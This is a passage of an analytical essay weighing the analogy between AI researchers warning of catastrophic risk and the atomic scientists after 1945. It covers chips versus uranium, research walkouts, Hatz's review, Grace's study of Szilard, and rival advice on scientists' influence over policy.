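The first premise is true but easy to satisfy. Both groups helped to build what they feared, and both worried about a race with a rival power. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) lists ten features that nuclear weapons and AI share and ten that only AI has. These counts don't show how close the resemblance is, because one difference could matter more than all the similarities. Most of the features also describe the technologies, so they are of little use in comparing the people giving the warnings.

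The second premise is much weaker. The atomic scientists had the same expertise, fame and remorse when they helped to win civilian control as when they failed to win international control, so those qualities can't explain why one campaign did better. Congress wanted a law on atomic energy and could pass it alone, whereas international control needed Stalin's consent. The history supports a narrower prediction, that AI researchers will find it easier to shape a bill Congress already means to pass than to get a treaty that a rival must sign. Even this prediction rests largely on one episode, and it could still be wrong if AI researchers' situation differs in a more important way.

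### A real bomb and a forecast catastrophe

When the atomic scientists went to Washington, nobody doubted that the bomb worked. AI has not yet caused mass deaths, so researchers who warn of extinction must first persuade people that the danger exists. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball calls that danger a story imposed by the AI industry.

Hiroshima had proved that one bomb could destroy a city, but the atomic scientists' warning that an arms race would end in a world war was a forecast, as AI researchers' warnings are. This makes the two groups' positions slightly more alike than they first appear.

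The Manhattan Project's physicists once considered whether a bomb might set fire to the atmosphere and kill everything on Earth. They couldn't test this safely, but they understood the physics well enough to calculate whether it would happen. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* quotes the novelist Pearl Buck's recollection that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance had been more than about three in a million. Bethe later said that ignition had never been possible.

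AI researchers have no agreed way to make this kind of calculation. The median answer of 5 per cent in Grace's 2023 survey is more than 16,000 times Compton's limit, but it summarises opinions. A company can dismiss an opinion more easily than Compton could have dismissed a calculation, which considerably weakens AI researchers' position.

AI researchers have one advantage over the atomic scientists because they are speaking before the danger has arrived. In 1946 the atomic scientists were asking Americans to give up bombs they already had. No government has a superintelligent AI to surrender, although a country that leads in AI may be almost as reluctant to give up its lead.

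### Private companies and a general-purpose product

The US government owned the bomb, the plants and the secrets in 1945, so Congress could decide with one law who would run them. Private companies build most advanced AI. Klyman and Piliero report that firms produced 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023, while governments produced two. A government needs new legal powers to direct this work, and the companies can lobby against those powers. This weakens the position of researchers who want Congress to act.

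Private ownership may strengthen researchers' influence inside a company. Gibbons compares the heads of frontier companies with American presidents, who have sole authority to launch nuclear weapons. Altman or Amodei can decide to release a model that might later harm millions of people through how others use it. Gibbons finds this concentration of power alarming, but it also means that a worried researcher may need to persuade only one person, and may know that person. Szilard never had such access to Truman. But a persuaded chief executive still has no authority over competitors, so Amodei could call for an industry-wide slowdown in September 2026 but could not order one.

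AI's usefulness makes limits on it harder to win. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* points out that nuclear power supplies less than 10 per cent of the world's energy, whereas AI has uses throughout the economy. Klyman and Piliero add that peaceful and military uses of nuclear technology are fairly easy to separate, but an AI system that helps chemists find drugs might also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. A strict limit on AI would therefore anger customers and investors who have no interest in weapons, whereas giving up atomic bombs in 1946 would have changed few people's daily lives.

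The AI Frontiers article also argues that a country either has nuclear weapons or does not, whereas AI's strategic value rises gradually with its performance. This could make modest limits easier to accept, since nobody would lose everything by agreeing to them. But the article concedes that superintelligence, which Hinton and Bengio want to ban, might give its creator a lasting advantage. The argument is therefore much stronger against treating today's chatbots like nuclear weapons than against Hinton and Bengio's warning.

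### Uranium, chips and software

Klyman and Piliero think the most important similarity between AI and nuclear weapons is that both need scarce physical inputs. A developer needs advanced chips, much as a bomb-maker needs enriched uranium or plutonium. The AI Frontiers article is more sceptical. It acknowledges that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the best chips, using machines from one Dutch company, ASML. But it cites large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips into China and predicts that Chinese companies will learn to make their own, in which case export controls would only delay China's access to them.

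Chips are hard to control, as the critics say, but so was uranium when the atomic scientists were campaigning. Groves's trust cornered nearly all the known supply, but that only delayed the Soviet bomb. The well-guarded uranium supply that the critics compare chips with did not exist at the time.

The difference is greater once the bomb or model has been built. Anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy them indefinitely, whereas a country that steals a bomb has only that one. Klyman and Piliero note that people can already download many models just one generation behind the best. This weakens the case of researchers who want governments to contain dangerous AI, because a single release could undo years of restraint. It is less of a problem for those who want to stop companies from training such systems.

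### Withholding labour

AI researchers' clearest advantage over the atomic scientists is that their work isn't finished. By October 1945 the atomic scientists had given the government a working bomb. AI companies still need researchers to build the next model, so the researchers could refuse to build it.

The atomic scientists also had this power before July 1945 but hardly used it. The CERN Courier recounts that few people at Los Alamos questioned whether to continue, even though Germany was close to defeat and they knew Japan lacked the resources to make a bomb. An essay in Common Dreams calls Rotblat the only scientist to resign from the project on ethical grounds, and the work continued after he left.

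Biologists did better in the 1970s. According to AI Impacts, a committee chaired by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues in 1974 to suspend certain experiments that combined the DNA of different organisms. They complied, although many disagreed about the danger. The next year, a conference in Asilomar, California, allowed most of the research to resume under strict guidelines, and the main American funder of medical research then made those guidelines a condition of its grants.

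An AI stoppage would be harder to organise than the biologists' pause. The biologists paused a few kinds of experiment, and most of them worked for universities that would not go bankrupt if a rival went first. Researchers who left one AI company could slow it down, but they might help its competitors. To stop the work, they would need to act with researchers at several companies, and probably in China.

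In 2023, OpenAI employees got Sam Altman reinstated as chief executive by threatening to leave, but nobody has organised a similar threat to stop a company from training a dangerous model.

AI that does AI research could take away researchers' power to slow a company by walking out. METR's study of Anthropic suggests that AI is already speeding up research there. If AI doubled what each researcher could do, a company that then lost half its researchers could in theory work as fast as it did before the doubling, though in practice researchers are not interchangeable. For a while, AI may give more power to the few who choose which experiments to run, because each of them would direct more work. But once AI can make those choices well, a walkout would do little to slow the company.

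This prediction about how companies will use AI could be wrong about the timing. If it is right, then within a few years, and perhaps much sooner, researchers will no longer be able to slow development by refusing to work. Resigning in protest could still matter, since Coxon's resignation mattered for what he told the public rather than for the work Anthropic lost.

### Hatz's review and its defence of the analogy

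Hatz offers the broadest defence of comparing AI with nuclear technology. She searched three academic databases and the wider web for English-language articles, preprints and policy reports, and followed up their references. She kept works that focused mainly on AI's risks or governance and drew explicitly on nuclear history or theory. She left out those that didn't engage closely with a nuclear example, made no recommendations for AI, or only called for existing agreements to cover military AI.

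This left 43 works, which she sorted into four problem areas. The table gives one example from each.

| Problem area | Nuclear precedent | Lesson or proposal for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early development of a powerful technology | Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project | Start safety research early, because secrecy will not keep rivals far behind |
| International security and strategy | Mutual assured destruction | Deter any country's bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it |
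| International institutions and agreements | Control of bomb material | Monitor chips, which are easier to check than software |
| Safety regulation within a country | Rules for nuclear power | Make developers show that risks are below a set limit |

Ord (2022) studied how the bomb was developed and drew a lesson about spying. He argued that even with security as tight as that at Los Alamos, a leading AI project would have little time for safety research before its rivals caught up.

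Hatz found that researchers use the analogy in three ways that do not depend on AI closely resembling the bomb. They adapt nuclear concepts, such as deterrence. They identify policies to avoid, either because those policies failed or because they worked for nuclear technology but would not work for AI. They also use the analogy to make radical proposals easier to discuss, because governments once took equally radical ones seriously.

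Hatz's defence is a good answer to critics who think that listing differences is enough to defeat the analogy. Someone can learn from the Baruch Plan's failure without believing that chips are just like uranium. But her selection rules favoured people who had found a lesson, so we can't tell from her review how often looking for one is a waste of time. Her defence also covers only borrowing ideas. Anyone who predicts that AI researchers will succeed or fail because the atomic scientists did still needs the two cases to be alike in whatever produced the result.

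### What the critics want instead

The critics mostly object to copying nuclear policy. Klyman and Piliero doubt that governments can contain AI, so they would concentrate on how countries behave. They cite a 1972 agreement under which American and Soviet warships had to warn each other of dangerous manoeuvres, and suggest that countries could give notice of AI incidents or large training runs. The AI Frontiers article favours bodies like the US Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization, which set standards for products that many people use. It argues that designing an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency takes time away from more practical work.

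Such standards might work well for harms that regulators can observe and correct. They would be less reassuring to someone who thinks the first serious failure could be irreversible, and that possibility is the main reason people compare AI to nuclear weapons.

Other critics worry about the analogy's effect on people who hear it. *Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford, warns that equating AI with nuclear attack risks repeating the all-or-nothing thinking behind some of the arms race's most dangerous moments. It proposes nuclear winter, the global cooling that could follow a nuclear war, as a better comparison.

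Officials have already used the analogy to argue for developing AI faster. Gibbons cites a congressional commission that in 2024 recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire advanced AI before China, and an energy secretary who called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" a few months later. A researcher who compares AI with the bomb to warn that it is too dangerous to build may instead convince officials that their country must have it first. This is the strongest practical objection to the analogy, because Truman's advisers responded to the Soviet test in much the same way.

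### Grace's study of Szilard

Before Grace led her surveys of AI researchers, she investigated whether Szilard had foreseen a dangerous technology years ahead and reduced the risk, as people concerned about AI had claimed. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, published her 72-page study and summarised it in *New report* (2015).

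Grace examined Szilard's actions separately. In 1934 he secretly patented the nuclear chain reaction, but the patent neither kept the idea from others nor interested the military. In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, the historian told Grace that other physicists had good reason to ignore Szilard at the time. His patent assumed a reaction that nobody had observed, and nobody discovered fission until the end of 1938.

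Szilard then asked physicists not to publish research that could help Germany build a bomb. He persuaded colleagues in the United States, Britain and Denmark, but the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie refused. According to MIRI, the paper he then published prompted several countries to start nuclear weapons programmes. Grace concluded that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project somewhat, but that this may not have mattered because Germany was far behind for other reasons.

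Leo Szilard's best-known action, the 1939 letter to Roosevelt that Einstein signed, led to a government committee on uranium. The historian Alex Wellerstein doubts that the letter affected when the United States built the bomb. He gives more credit to British scientists, who concluded in 1941 that a bomb was practical, and to Vannevar Bush, who had the power to turn a small research effort into a production programme.

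Grace's method is a good model for such comparisons because she checked the story before drawing a lesson from it and asked what would have happened if Szilard had done nothing. MIRI cautioned that nobody had independently vetted her conclusions. But the institute was trying to prevent a distant danger, so it had reason to prefer a more encouraging result than hers.

Szilard's case fits early work on AI risk well. AI Impacts, the research group Grace co-founded, explains that the threat he foresaw was new, would probably arrive abruptly, and gave him little chance to learn from feedback. Its *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* looked for other examples and found none that was clearly as far-sighted. The fit is worse now because researchers in 2026 can study AI agents that have broken into real computer systems, whereas Szilard patented a reaction that had not yet been discovered. Hatz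 similarly argues that, for the field as a whole, the most relevant analogy may change faster than scholars can study it.

Wellerstein thinks the campaign against publication was Szilard's most important contribution, because it started physicists on a system of secrecy. Scientists first censored themselves, then their journals censored them, and by 1943 the army had taken over. The people who set up the early system expected it to be temporary. After the war, Szilard fought the secrecy his campaign had helped create. AI researchers who urge companies to hide dangerous methods could likewise find that secrecy rules later stop them from giving a warning.

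### Whether to follow the atomic scientists

Commentators who look at the same history give AI researchers almost opposite advice. In The Atlantic's *The Scientists Who Understood Their Obligation to Humanity*, John Mark Hansen, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, urges them to follow the Chicago physicists' example. He argues that people who create a powerful technology have the expertise and the duty to help society manage it, and that the public should make the major decisions. He compares companies' private ownership of scientific ideas with the military secrecy the physicists resented. Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* (2026) also concludes that scientists have considerable influence, and therefore responsibility.

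Posner's *Are AI Scientists Reliving The Past?* (2026) describes the atomic scientists differently, as people who felt powerless because they had no authority to impose limits. Yet Posner and Hansen both credit the Einstein letter with launching the Manhattan Project. If Wellerstein is right, they overestimate what a letter from famous scientists can do, and persuading a government not to build a weapon is usually harder than persuading it to build one.

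Hansen's moral argument can still hold despite this correction, since people may have a duty to warn even if they are likely to fail. Fujimoto and Benz make a more practical request, that AI researchers help lead research on arms control for military AI, because diplomats lack the technical methods to verify an agreement. The success of that approach depends more on whether researchers can invent a test that rival governments will trust than on their fame or persuasiveness.

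Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis studied how Szilard and Bohr failed to influence nuclear policy. In *The scientists, the statesmen and the bomb*, they conclude that prestige, access, expertise and good arguments are not enough, and that "to reliably affect decision-making, you must yourself be the decision-maker". Bohr's experience supports their conclusion, since Roosevelt encouraged him in 1944 but then signed a secret agreement with Churchill that recommended putting Bohr under surveillance.

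But Burja and Lerangis chose cases of failure. The scientists who shaped the Atomic Energy Act were not decision-makers, and neither were the advisers who helped persuade Eisenhower to negotiate over nuclear tests. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a reviewer of their report accepts only a weaker version of their argument, that people who want to influence institutions need to understand them. A commenter there adds that the Asilomar biologists succeeded without being more influential than Bohr, perhaps because governments' interests were closer to theirs.

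The stronger version is also awkward for AI, because the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic followed something close to Burja and Lerangis's advice and ended up building what they feared. In *Why would anyone build it?*, Tallarita (2026) finds that AI developers' reasons for continuing sound very much like those of the Manhattan Project's scientists. He therefore thinks that if superintelligence is possible, somebody is extremely likely to build it.
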